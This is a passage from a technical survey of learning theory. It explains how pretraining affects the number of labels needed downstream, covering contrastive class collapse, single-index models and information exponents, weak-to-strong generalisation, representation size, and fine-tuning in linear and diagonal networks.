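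Gradient descent reaches its final solution indirectly, with the weights first aligning with the leading direction of the class averages. If the class feature has strength $\phi$ and fluffiness has a nonzero average $\mu$ over all animals, the two candidates for this direction have eigenvalues $\phi^2$ and $1+\mu^2$, and the second includes fluffiness. When $1+\mu^2>\phi^2$, the second direction leads, and the encoder provably learns to distinguish the subclasses early in training.

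Xue and colleagues saw the later loss only in experiments. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with labels for 20 superclasses and tested how well a linear head could recover the 100 original classes. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 superclasses never dropped. They conjecture that gradient descent moves towards simpler solutions, such as the one with the smallest weights, but theorists haven't settled which solutions it reaches in such problems.

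### Easy features crowd out useful ones

Contrastive learning without labels has a different weakness, *feature suppression*, in which an easy but irrelevant feature displaces the one that determines the class. In the model of Xue and colleagues, the augmentation graph of a finite training set has a separate piece for each image. The loss is equally low whether the encoder distinguishes images by the grass background, the fluffiness or the species, so the choice depends on the size of the weights, with smaller weights preferred. To produce an output of variance 1 from a feature of variance $V$, the encoder needs a weight of $1/\sqrt V$, which is 1.25 for $V=0.64$ but 0.5 for $V=4$. With only $r$ outputs, the smallest-weight solution keeps the $r$ directions of largest variance, counting the constant direction as having variance 1. If the class feature isn't among them, the encoder ignores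 it completely.

A larger representation solves this problem. Xue and colleagues added random bits to CIFAR-100 images as an extra channel that augmentation does not change. Increasing the width parameter of a ResNet-18 from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the 20 superclasses from 23.5% to 57.4%. This parameter widens the whole network, so the larger representation may not account for all of the gain.

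Increasing $r$ does not help when the augmentation preserves the irrelevant feature better than the relevant one. Suppose every image has a unique background, and the augmentation disturbs the class feature slightly but keeps the background intact. The smallest-weight solution then drops the class feature at any $r$. An augmentation that disrupts the background, for example by changing its colours, fixes this.

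### Combining the two losses

A weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses can avoid both failures. The supervised part breaks the tie in favour of the class feature, and the unsupervised part fills the remaining outputs with the features of largest variance. If fluffiness has enough variance to be among these, Xue and colleagues prove that the smallest-weight solution retains both it and the class feature. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit added, they report these accuracies:

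| Pretraining loss | 100 classes | 20 superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.13% | 61.10% |
| Unsupervised | 34.11% | 52.32% |
| Both, with weight 0.8 on the supervised part | 35.72% | 63.94% |

How much weight the unsupervised part needs depends on the temperature $\tau$. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, find the exact threshold for the softmax loss that practitioners use. With $K$ classes and many images in each, the best representations avoid collapse if and only if the unsupervised weight exceeds

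$$\frac{K}{K-1+e^{K/((K-1)\tau)}}.$$

For ten classes the threshold is 0.55 at $\tau=0.5$ but only 0.00015 at $\tau=0.1$, a common setting. The calculation treats the representations of the training images as points that can move freely, so it doesn't show which features an encoder will use on new images.

A network that avoids complete collapse doesn't necessarily transfer well. The same paper pretrained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at $\tau=0.1$ and fitted linear heads for 11 other classification tasks. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 69.1% with equal weights on the supervised and unsupervised losses, and 63.1% with the unsupervised loss alone. Compared with the supervised loss alone, keeping some variation within classes therefore raised accuracy by about one point, while giving up the labels lowered it by about five.

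## How a pretrained starting point shortens gradient descent

Gradient descent from random weights can fail to learn a task even when the labelled dataset contains enough information for it. Pretraining can then help by moving the weights to a point where gradient descent makes progress. This partly explains Zhang and Cao's fine-tuning result, in which pretraining gives the signal a head start over the noise. The effect is easiest to measure in a model with a single unknown direction.

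### One hidden direction

In a *single-index model*, the label depends on the input only through its inner product with a fixed vector $u$ of length 1:

$$y=f(u\cdot x)+\text{noise}.$$

The function $f$ is called the *link*. The learner is given $f$ but not $u$. It uses squared loss to train a single neuron that outputs $f(w\cdot x)$, where the weight vector $w$ also has length 1. The correlation $m=w\cdot u$ measures its progress. It is 0 when $w$ is perpendicular to $u$ and 1 when $w=u$.

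*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) shows that one number, the *information exponent* $k$, largely determines how many examples this takes. Let $z$ be a standard Gaussian variable. From degree 1 upwards, the Hermite polynomials are $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The information exponent is the degree of the first one whose product with $f(z)$ has a nonzero average. The label counts below are for standard Gaussian inputs and online gradient descent, which uses each example once. They omit logarithmic factors for $k\ge3$.

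| Link $f(z)$ | Information exponent | Labels needed from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| $z$, $z^3$, ReLU, sigmoid | 1 | slightly more than $d$ |
| $z^2$, $\lvert z\rvert$ | 2 | between $d\log d$ and $d(\log d)^2$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $d^2$ |
| Hermite polynomial of degree $k\ge3$ | $k$ | $d^{k-1}$ |

A small change to the link can affect the exponent substantially. The cubic $z^3$ has exponent 1 because it has an upward trend, which a linear fit would detect. Subtracting $3z$ removes exactly that trend and raises the exponent to 3.

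### Why a random start is slow

The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random vector each averages $1/d$. The correlation of a random start with $u$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Near zero correlation, the average loss falls only in proportion to $m^k$. With step size $\delta/d$, one step of gradient descent changes the correlation by roughly

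$$\frac{\delta}{d}\,c\,m^{k-1}+\text{noise},$$

where $c$ is a constant. At $k=3$ and $d=10{,}000$, the factor $m^{k-1}$ is 0.0001.

Without noise, a random start would need about $(d/\delta)\,d^{(k-2)/2}$ steps to reach a substantial correlation when $k\ge3$. A larger $\delta$ would reduce this number, but the noise adds up to about $\delta\sqrt n/d$ over $n$ steps and would exceed the starting correlation of $1/\sqrt d$ unless $\delta$ is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Substituting $\delta\approx\sqrt{d/n}$ into the number of steps gives $n\approx d^{k-1}$.

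Once the correlation is substantial, about $d$ further examples are enough for any $k$. Ben Arous and colleagues call the two stages *search* and *descent*, and prove that search uses nearly all the data when $k\ge2$. In their simulations with $d=3{,}000$ and the link $z^3-3z$, they gave runs from random starts 90 million examples, and search used most of them. Runs that began at a correlation of 0.5 converged rapidly when given 1.5 million examples.

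### Starting from the direction of greatest variance

Unlabelled standard Gaussian inputs contain no information about the target direction, as in the Gaussian example of Ge and colleagues. Jones-McCormick and colleagues therefore give the inputs extra variance $\lambda$ along a direction $v$, called the *spike*, which has correlation $\rho$ with the target $u$. Neither $\lambda$ nor $\rho$ shrinks as $d$ grows. Pretraining uses PCA on $N$ unlabelled inputs to estimate $v$. Online gradient descent then starts with this estimate as its weight vector and rescales the weights to length 1 after each step.

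They prove that this recovers $u$ when $N$ and $n$ are both slightly more than $d$, meaning that $N/d$ and $n/d$ can grow arbitrarily slowly. From a random start, the correlation with $u$ stays near zero whenever $n$ is much smaller than $d^2$. At $d=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, a little over 10,000 labels are enough from the pretrained start, while a random start needs at least 100 million.

The positive result requires $v$ to lie in a region around $u$ where the average gradient step both increases the correlation with $u$ and shrinks the part of $w$ that points along the rest of the spike. The size of this region depends on $f$ and $\lambda$. The negative result requires $f$ to have an information exponent of at least 3 and the square of $f$ to have a positive second-order trend. All Hermite polynomials of degree 3 or more meet both conditions. Both results also limit the step size,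 requiring $n\delta^2/d$ to go to zero when training starts from the pretrained point and to stay bounded when it starts from a random one.

PCA itself doesn't need many unlabelled inputs here. At $\lambda=1$, the spiked covariance formula gives its estimate a correlation with $v$ of 0.90 from ten inputs per dimension and 0.99 from a hundred. PCA can't distinguish $v$ from $-v$, though, so when the sign matters the learner needs some labels to choose it.

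Jones-McCormick and colleagues simulated the link $z^3-3z$ with $d=1{,}000$, $\lambda=1$ and $\rho=0.45$. They used 1.5 million labels, which they expected to be enough for a random start to succeed without the spike. The pretrained start reached the target, while the random start made little or no progress. Two other runs started at a correlation of 0.25 with $u$ but had different components along the rest of the spike. They behaved very differently, so the starting correlation with the target doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The plot shows only one run from each starting point.

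### A trap at zero correlation

The spike that makes pretraining possible also makes the random start worse. When $v=u$, Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove that a random start fails however many labels there are, provided $n\delta^2/d$ is much smaller than $d^{1/3}$. This condition requires the step size to shrink as the number of labels grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out escape with larger steps.

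For the link $z^3-3z$, a direct calculation shows what goes wrong. Near zero correlation, the average loss is a constant plus

$$18\lambda\,m^2-\big[12(1+\lambda)^3+18\lambda^2(1+\lambda)\big]\,m^3 .$$

Turning $w$ towards the spike makes the neuron's output vary more, which adds an error proportional to $m^2$. The benefit of agreeing with the labels is proportional to $m^3$, so the error outweighs it when $m$ is small. At $\lambda=0.5$, the loss rises until $m$ reaches about 0.13 and then falls. In simulations at the same $\lambda$, a run that started at $m=0.1$ drifted back to zero and one that started at $m=0.25$ reached the target, as the calculation predicts. A random start in 1,000 dimensions has an $m$ of about 0.03.

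In their abstract, Jones-McCormick and colleagues describe such settings as an exponential improvement over random initialisation. The example with $v=u$ is extreme, however, because PCA solves the whole problem up to sign before gradient descent begins.

### Starting from a related task

A starting point can also come from another labelled task. Jones-McCormick and colleagues analyse this case with standard Gaussian inputs and the same link for both tasks. If the starting correlation with the new target is about $d^{-\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ between 0 and ½, online gradient descent succeeds with somewhat more than

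$$d^{\,1+2\zeta(k-2)}$$

labels, up to logarithms, for $k\ge2$. In 10,000 dimensions this gives:

| Starting correlation | Labels for $k=3$ | Labels for $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, as at random | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 0.1 ($\zeta=\tfrac14$) | 1 million | 100 million |
| fixed as $d$ grows ($\zeta=0$) | slightly more than 10,000 | slightly more than 10,000 |

At $k=2$ the saving is only logarithmic, and at $k=1$ there is none. The theorem takes the starting vector as given. If online gradient descent has to find that vector from a random start on a source task with the same link, it needs $d^{k-1}$ source labels. Transfer then moves the search to the source task, which is worthwhile if source labels are easy to get or several downstream tasks can use the same starting vector.

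### The same directions with a new outer function

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, keep the hidden directions fixed and change the function applied to them. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ in $r$ hidden directions, plus noise. They pretrain a two-layer ReLU network in three steps:

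1. Subtract the constant and the linear trend from the source labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay chosen to erase the random starting weights.
3. Train the head.

After step 2, a neuron with initial weights $w$ has new weights that are, on average, nearly proportional to $Hw$, where $H$ is the matrix of the target's average second derivatives. Since the target doesn't change along irrelevant directions, $H$ maps every vector into the span of the relevant directions. The theorem requires $H$ to have rank $r$, so that no relevant direction is lost. For the link $z^3-3z$, the average second derivative is zero, so the step doesn't recover any relevant directions.

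Pretraining takes about $d^2r$ source labels. The learner then freezes the first layer and retrains the head on a different polynomial of degree $p$ in the same directions. If the network is wide enough, the excess risk, measured by absolute error, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{r^p\kappa^{2p}}{n}}+\frac1{n^{1/4}},$$

where $\kappa$ is large when $H$ is weak in one of the relevant directions. The number of downstream labels doesn't depend on $d$.

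The paper says that training from scratch takes $d^{\Omega(p)}$ labels. This is based on a lower bound for algorithms that use noisy averages of the label times a function of the input, which are similar to gradient descent but not identical to it. The paper also cites a different algorithm, by Chen and Meka, that needs only order $d$ labels when $r$ and $p$ are fixed.

No learner starting from scratch can succeed with much fewer than order $d$ labels. To see why, take $r=1$ and $n$ labelled inputs, with $n$ smaller than $d$. The labels depend on $u$ only through its component in the span of those inputs, which has length about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The rest of $u$ can point in any direction perpendicular to the inputs without changing a label. With $n=d/100$, no learner can expect a correlation above about 0.1. Sharing the hidden directions therefore does reduce the number of downstream labels needed,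 but only in very high dimensions. The $n^{-1/4}$ term alone requires 10,000 labels to reach 0.1, and at $d$ = 1 million the source task would need more than a trillion labels.

### What labelled data can do without pretraining

The advantage that Jones-McCormick and colleagues prove is much less robust, because their random-start results apply only to online gradient descent. As in the factor model, a learner with only labelled data could ignore the labels on some inputs and pretrain on those. PCA and the gradient descent after it each need slightly more than $d$ inputs, so this learner would need roughly twice as many labels as one with separate unlabelled data, whereas the theorems suggest it would need $d$ times as many.

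The trap when $v=u$ is also easy to avoid. The extra variance along $u$ gives the labels a linear trend, so averaging each input times its label gives a vector that points roughly along $u$. With the link $z^3-3z$, $\lambda=0.5$, $d=1{,}000$ and 10,000 noiseless labels, this vector's correlation with $u$ is about 0.83, far beyond the barrier at 0.13. Gradient descent doesn't use this trend because the neuron's activation is the same function as the link. At low correlation, the neuron's output has almost no linear trend, so the trend in the labels doesn't affect its average gradient.

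Even without a spike, a learner can transform the labels before using them. For the link $z^3-3z$ without noise, a label above 2 occurs only when $u\cdot x$ is above 2. About 2.3% of standard Gaussian inputs have such labels, so 44,000 labelled inputs include about 1,000 of them. In 1,000 dimensions, the average of those inputs has a correlation of about 0.92 with $u$. Online gradient descent from a random start needs on the order of a million labels. Looking at the inputs that go with a given label is called *inverse regression*, an idea that the *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) traces to Li in 1991.

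Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the *generative exponent* $k^\star$ as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials, so efficient algorithms can learn every polynomial link from about $d$ labels. For $z^2e^{-z^2}$ it is 4. They prove that two broad classes of efficient algorithm need about $d^{k^\star/2}$ labels when $k^\star\ge2$, and they give an efficient algorithm that matches this number. Exhaustive search needs only order $d$. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) adds that very noisy labels can make learning computationally hard even when the generative exponent is small.

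### Small changes to gradient descent

Ordinary training can transform labels without anyone choosing a transformation. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) studies a neuron with an output weight $a$. For each example, training first updates $a$ with learning rate $\eta$, which adds a term proportional to the label $y$, and then updates $w$ on the same example. The gradient for $w$ contains the product $ya$, so it gains a term in $y^2$. Squaring the labels lowers the information exponent of $z^3-3z$ from 3 to 2.

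This helps only when $\eta$ is above about $1/\sqrt d$. Below that, the $y^2$ term is too weak and the number of labels needed stays at $d^2$. Above it, the number falls as $d/\eta^2$. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs 100 million labels at $\eta=0.01$, a million at 0.1 and 10,000 at 1. Taking two gradient steps on the same batch has a similar effect, again only if the first step is large enough. Reusing data also helps for quadratic links. One pass of online gradient descent needs about $d\log d$ examples for these links, and *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that repeated steps on the full dataset need fewer.

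Another remedy for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others is *preconditioning*, which rescales the gradient to correct for this. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025) show in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* that plain gradient descent fails to learn useful single-index features from such inputs. Multiplying each layer's gradient by the inverse covariance of that layer's inputs, as in the KFAC method, greatly improves the features. In their experiments, batch normalisation and Adam, the most widely used optimiser, help only mildly.

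Without such changes, gradient descent does search slowly. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove a lower bound of about $d^{k-1}$ labels for two-layer networks with standard Gaussian inputs and bounded links. Their version of gradient descent doesn't rescale the weights to length 1 and allows larger steps than earlier proofs did. Rescaling therefore isn't the cause of the slow search, though Barzilai and Shamir note that transforming labels or reusing batches can give better results.

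### Two classes instead of real-valued labels

The labels in both pretraining theorems are real numbers, and the losses measure numerical error. In a two-class version, $y$ would be 1 or −1, with probabilities that depend on $u\cdot x$. The average gradient under squared loss would have the same form, with $f$ replaced by the average label at each value of $u\cdot x$, so the pull should still be weak near zero correlation. The theorems themselves don't apply, because they assume noise that is independent of the input, while a class label is noisier for inputs near a boundary. Classifiers also usually train with cross-entropy, which has a different gradient.

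Replacing a numerical label with its sign can make a hard learning problem easy. If the class is the sign of $z^3-3z$, the label times $z$ averages −0.44, so the information exponent is 1. A learner can then find the direction from about $d$ labels by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results.

But if a two-class problem is hard, transforming the labels won't help. When the label $y$ is either 1 or −1, any function of it can be written as $a+by$, which has the same information exponent as $y$ unless $b=0$, so the information and generative exponents are equal. For example, the sign of $z^3-3z$ changes at 0 and at ±1.73. Moving the outer changes to ±1.18 (exactly $\sqrt{2\log 2}$) removes the linear trend and raises both exponents to 3. The lower bound of Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues is then $d^{1.5}$ labels, or about a million in 10,000 dimensions, for the classes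 of algorithm they consider. Starting with a fixed correlation would plausibly reduce the number needed to order $d$. Pretraining may therefore have a more robust advantage in some classification problems than in the regression problems above, but only if a good start can't be found from the labelled inputs themselves, as it can when there is a spike.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

When a strong pretrained language model trains on labels produced by a weaker one, it often becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains it using the spiked inputs and PCA starting point of Jones-McCormick and colleagues. The weak model has a direction $u_{\text{weak}}$ correlated with $u$, and it labels each input $x$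 with $f(u_{\text{weak}}\cdot x)$. The strong model trains on those labels by online gradient descent. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also uses single-index models.

From a random start, the student learns nothing even from true labels if $n$ is only a fixed multiple of $d$ and $f$ has an information exponent of at least 3. After pretraining, it may start inside a region around $u$ where

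$$\nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w)\cdot(w-u)\;\ge\;\mu\|w-u\|^2-\phi\|w-u\| .$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the average loss on the weak labels, $\mu$ measures the pull towards the true target, and $\phi$ bounds the bias that the weak labels add to the gradient. Gradient descent moves the student towards $u$ until the bias balances the pull. If the spike is strong and well aligned, the bias small and the steps short, the student stays in the region with high probability. The bound on its average squared distance from $u$ falls towards

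$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where $G$ measures the size of the random gradients.

This does not fully explain how a student outperforms its supervisor. A student that copies the supervisor exactly has zero loss on the weak labels, so the gradient vanishes at $w=u_{\text{weak}}$. If the supervisor lies inside the region, the inequality then implies $\|u_{\text{weak}}-u\|\le\phi/\mu$. The $2\phi^2/\mu^2$ in the student's bound is therefore at least twice the supervisor's squared distance from $u$. If the supervisor lies outside the region, a student that starts inside is already closer to $u$ before training on any weak labels. This advantage comes from PCA, and the theorem shows that training preserves it. The region's radius in the proof is also only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for three example activations, although it reached about 50 degrees in simulations.

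In those simulations, students that started with a correlation of at least 0.7 quickly beat their supervisor, while those that started at 0.1 never did. With longer training, the successful students' error slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's, as one would expect if they were learning to copy the supervisor, so stopping early matters.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models of about a billion parameters served as weak supervisors, and the students learned to predict which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless. Students built on early checkpoints, such as the first 15 from Pythia, essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Students built on later checkpoints did beat it, and then their accuracy levelled off. Student accuracy correlated more strongly with how well a linear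 probe could read the relevant concept from the checkpoint ($R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness) than with the pretraining loss. However, these students trained only a linear head on a frozen network, which doesn't require searching for a hidden direction from a nearly uninformative start. The experiment therefore supports the value of pretrained representations but doesn't test the trap in the theorem.

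## How frozen, fine-tuned and adapted representations use downstream labels

A good encoder saves labels only if the second stage of training uses it. The learner can train a linear probe on the frozen encoder, fine-tune the encoder, or freeze the pretrained parts and train a small network between them. These methods differ in how much must be learned from the labels. Nearly all the theory of this stage concerns regression.

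### How many directions to keep

A larger representation gives a linear head more weights to fit, so it needs more labels, while a smaller one may leave out information relevant to the task. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) find the best size in a model they can solve exactly. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is $\lambda>1$. The learner keeps the first $r$ principal components of $N$ unlabelled inputs. It then uses least squares on $n$ labelled inputs to fit a linear target with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

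All these numbers except $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$ grow in fixed proportion. For $r<n$, their formula for the expected squared error on a new input simplifies to

$$\text{error}=\frac{\sigma^2+\text{lost signal}}{1-r/n}.$$

The lost signal is the variance in the target that no linear function of the kept directions can predict. Keeping more directions reduces the lost signal but also shrinks the denominator, and the error grows without bound as $r$ approaches $n$.

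The best $r$ depends on how much of the target lies along the spike. Suppose the unlabelled data are unlimited, so that PCA finds the spike exactly, and the labelled inputs have the same spike. Let the target's weight vector have length 1, with a share $a$ of its squared length along the spike. The other directions all have the same variance, so PCA has no reason to prefer one over another, and the lost signal is $(1-a)(1-r/d)$. In this case the best choice is always to keep either the spike alone or everything. With $d=1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the excess risks are:

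| Labels $n$ | All 1,000 directions | Spike only, $a=0.9$ | Spike only, $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 11,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Keeping all the directions is equivalent to ordinary least squares without pretraining. Pretraining therefore helps the well-aligned task up to 11,000 labels but the half-aligned task only up to 3,000. When the labels are noisier, pretraining keeps helping up to a larger number of labels on both tasks.

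At $\lambda=2$, PCA can't find the spike until $N$ exceeds $d$, so a learner with fewer unlabelled inputs should keep all $d$ dimensions. PCA on the labelled inputs is a poor substitute, because with 2,000 of them the squared cosine between the first principal component and the spike is only a third. Tinati and Tu's threshold on $N/n$ assumes a fixed representation size, whereas here the best size depends on both $N$ and $n$.

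Njaradi and colleagues tested the pattern by classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They applied PCA to representations from checkpoints of the Pythia language models and fitted linear classifiers. With 2,000 labels, later pretraining checkpoints did best with stronger compression. With many more labels, accuracy kept rising with $r$. With about 100 labels, the best $r$ was large again, which they attribute to weak alignment between the task and the main directions of the representation. On nine language tasks, corrupting some of the training labels lowered the best $r$, as the formula predicts.

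### When fine-tuning distorts good features

A frozen encoder can't adapt to the task, but fine-tuning can damage features that were already right. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) analyses this problem for a linear encoder $B$ with a linear head $v$. The gradient changes $B$ only along directions in the span of the training inputs. The head changes at the same time, and it applies to every direction, including those in which $B$ has not changed.

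In a simple example, the target is $y=x_1+x_2$, the encoder already outputs the perfect feature $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and all the training inputs have $x_2=0$. Linear probing sets the head to $\sqrt2$ and predicts the target correctly on all inputs. Fine-tuning from a head of zero increases the head and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ together until their product fits the training data. The head stops at 0.88 instead of 1.41, while the encoder's weight on $x_2$ stays the same, so the network predicts $x_1+0.62x_2$.

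Kumar and colleagues prove that with perfect features and a random head, fine-tuning has a positive error outside the span of the training inputs at every moment of training, so early stopping doesn't help. Linear probing has none. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on inputs like the training data. Their remedy is to fit the head first and then fine-tune everything, since a good head has less need to change. They prove that this works only for perfect features, where probing alone would do. Their experiments on image classification are more informative:

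| Method | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The same mechanism could matter without distribution shift when labels are scarce, because a small training set leaves many directions uncovered. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which probing could outperform fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on every dataset with more than about 30 examples per class.

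*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the explanation to classification with cross-entropy. It finds that probing makes the head's weights much larger. A small change in the representation can then change the output, so fine-tuning moves the features less. The analysis assumes the kernel regime, so it covers small adjustments to existing features but not the learning of new ones. In *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?* (2024), Jiang, Cheng and Li report that fine-tuned classifiers keep only a modest part of what the pretrained network encodes, but that networks trained from scratch learn little of that part.

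### Adding one new feature

Some tasks need a feature that pretraining didn't supply. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, assume that the inputs are standard Gaussian and the label is the sum of $M+1$ ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors. The pretrained network has exact copies of $M$ of these neurons, plus one spare neuron with tiny random weights.

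The head trains so much faster than the hidden layer that it always fits the current features as well as possible. Because the spare neuron is small, the head gives it a large output weight, which in turn gives it a large gradient. A neuron of length $\ell$ turns at a speed proportional to $1/\ell^2$, so one with a hundredth of the usual length turns 10,000 times as fast. In the limit, the spare neuron aligns with the missing direction before the others move at all.

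The theorem requires only order $d$ labels, a number that doesn't grow with $M$, provided $M$ exceeds a constant and $d$ is at least of order $M^2$. Boursier and Flammarion argue that any learner without the pretrained neurons needs at least order $Md$ labels to recover the target exactly, because there are about $Md$ unknown weights and each noiseless label gives one equation. The advantage therefore holds over any method that trains from scratch, but it assumes perfect pretraining.

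The simulation had $M=20$, $d=500$ and 4,000 labels, fewer than the 10,000 unknown weights. Ordinary fine-tuning fitted the training data but distorted the old features and generalised poorly. Probing first only delayed the distortion. The probed head gives the old neurons the wrong output weights to compensate for the missing neuron, and later corrections to the head distort the features. Training the head faster or penalising movement of the hidden weights avoided most of the damage, but both took more passes through the data.

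### Diagonal linear networks

For a more detailed account of how starting weights affect fine-tuning, theorists use *diagonal linear networks*. These compute an ordinary linear function $\beta\cdot x$, but each coefficient is a product of two trainable weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta_i$, gradient descent with very small steps changes the coefficient at the rate

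$$\frac{d\beta_i}{dt}=-(u_i^2+v_i^2)\,g_i .$$

A coefficient with both weights at 1 moves 10,000 times as fast as one with both at 0.01. So when the weights start tiny, the first coefficients to grow become much larger than the rest, and they may fit the labels before the others have moved.

This matters when there are fewer labels than coefficients, because many choices of $\beta$ then fit the labels equally well. Suppose the only constraint is $\beta_1+2\beta_2=2$. Tiny starting weights lead to $(0,1)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Large ones lead to $(0.4,0.8)$, which has the smallest sum of squares. Researchers call training from tiny weights *rich* and training from large weights *lazy*, which corresponds to the kernel regime. Rich training needs fewer labels when the labels depend on only a few coordinates.

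### Four ways to reuse the first layer

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, pretrain such a network, keep the first layer, and reset the head to a chosen scale $g$. They use two copies of each product with opposite signs, so that the fine-tuned predictor can start at zero. Among all solutions that fit the downstream labels, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty on $\beta_i$ depends on

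$$\kappa_i=2(1+b)\Big(c+\sqrt{c^2+(\beta_i^{\text{pre}})^2}\Big)+g^2,$$

where $\beta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained coefficient and $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The balance $b$ runs from $-1$, where all that weight is in the second layer, to 1, where it is all in the first. The penalty is about $\beta_i^2/(2\kappa_i)$ for coefficients much smaller than $\kappa_i$, and close to proportional to $|\beta_i|$ for much larger ones. This leads to four regimes:

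| Starting weights | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ near $-1$, $g$ near 0 | $\sum\lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | Sparse, ignores pretraining |
| $c$ and $g$ near 0, $b$ near 1 | $\sum\beta_i^2/\lvert\beta_i^{\text{pre}}\rvert$ | Reuses pretrained coordinates, with no sparsity among them |
| $c$ or $g$ very large | $\sum\beta_i^2$ | Neither sparse nor dependent on pretraining |
| $c$ and $g$ small, $b$ in between | Intermediate | Partly sparse, partly reuses pretraining |

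No setting gives both full sparsity and full reuse. For example, with $c=0.001$, $g=0$, and coefficients of 3.16 in both tasks, the penalty for placing a coefficient on a new coordinate rather than a pretrained one is 26 times as large at $b=1$, 15 times as large at $b=0$, and 2.7 times as large at $b=-0.99$.

Lowering $b$ raises the error if the downstream task uses all the pretrained coordinates, but reduces it if the task uses only a tenth of them, because the network then also has to learn which ones to drop. When pretraining has too little data to recover its own target, a negative $b$ can help even if the downstream task uses all the coordinates, since it lets fine-tuning correct the mistakes from pretraining. Anguita and colleagues calculate the errors with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, and their simulations agree with the calculations.

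They also tested the idea on classification by pretraining a ResNet-18 on 98 CIFAR-100 classes and fine-tuning it on the other two, for each of fifty random splits. Making the early layers smaller before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the ordering of the scales wasn't always consistent. Making all the weights larger reduced accuracy.

### Twenty relevant coordinates out of ten thousand

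Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start fine-tuning from the pretrained predictor itself instead of resetting it to zero. The two weights of each coordinate start almost equal in size, so coordinates absent from the pretrained predictor start with tiny weights. To leading order, the penalty is then

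$$\sum_{i\ \text{new}}|\beta_i|\;+\sum_{i\ \text{inherited}}\big(|\beta_i|-\mathrm{sign}(\beta_i^{\text{pre}})\,\beta_i\big).$$

An inherited coefficient incurs no penalty if it keeps its sign and a penalty of $2|\beta_i|$ if it changes sign, regardless of its pretrained magnitude. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of labels needed by identifying the relevant coordinates and the signs of their coefficients, even if the magnitudes are wrong.

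Suppose the target uses $s$ coordinates. Let $m$ be the number of these that are missing from the pretrained predictor or have the wrong sign, and let $f$ be the number of irrelevant coordinates that it contains. Without label noise, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning recovers the target exactly from order

$$s+f+m\log d$$

labels. With noise, the bound has the extra terms $m^2+mf$, which they suspect are an artefact of the proof.

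They compare this with the *Lasso*, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients. A *weighted* Lasso penalises the inherited coordinates less than the others. It uses the same list of coordinates as fine-tuning, but the user has to supply that list explicitly. For $d=10{,}000$ and $s=20$, ignoring constants and confidence terms, the label counts are:

| Inherited from pretraining | Fine-tuning, no noise | Fine-tuning, noise | Lasso, noise |
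|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 204 | 604 | 184 (unweighted) |
| 18 relevant coordinates, correct signs | 38 | 42 | 70 |
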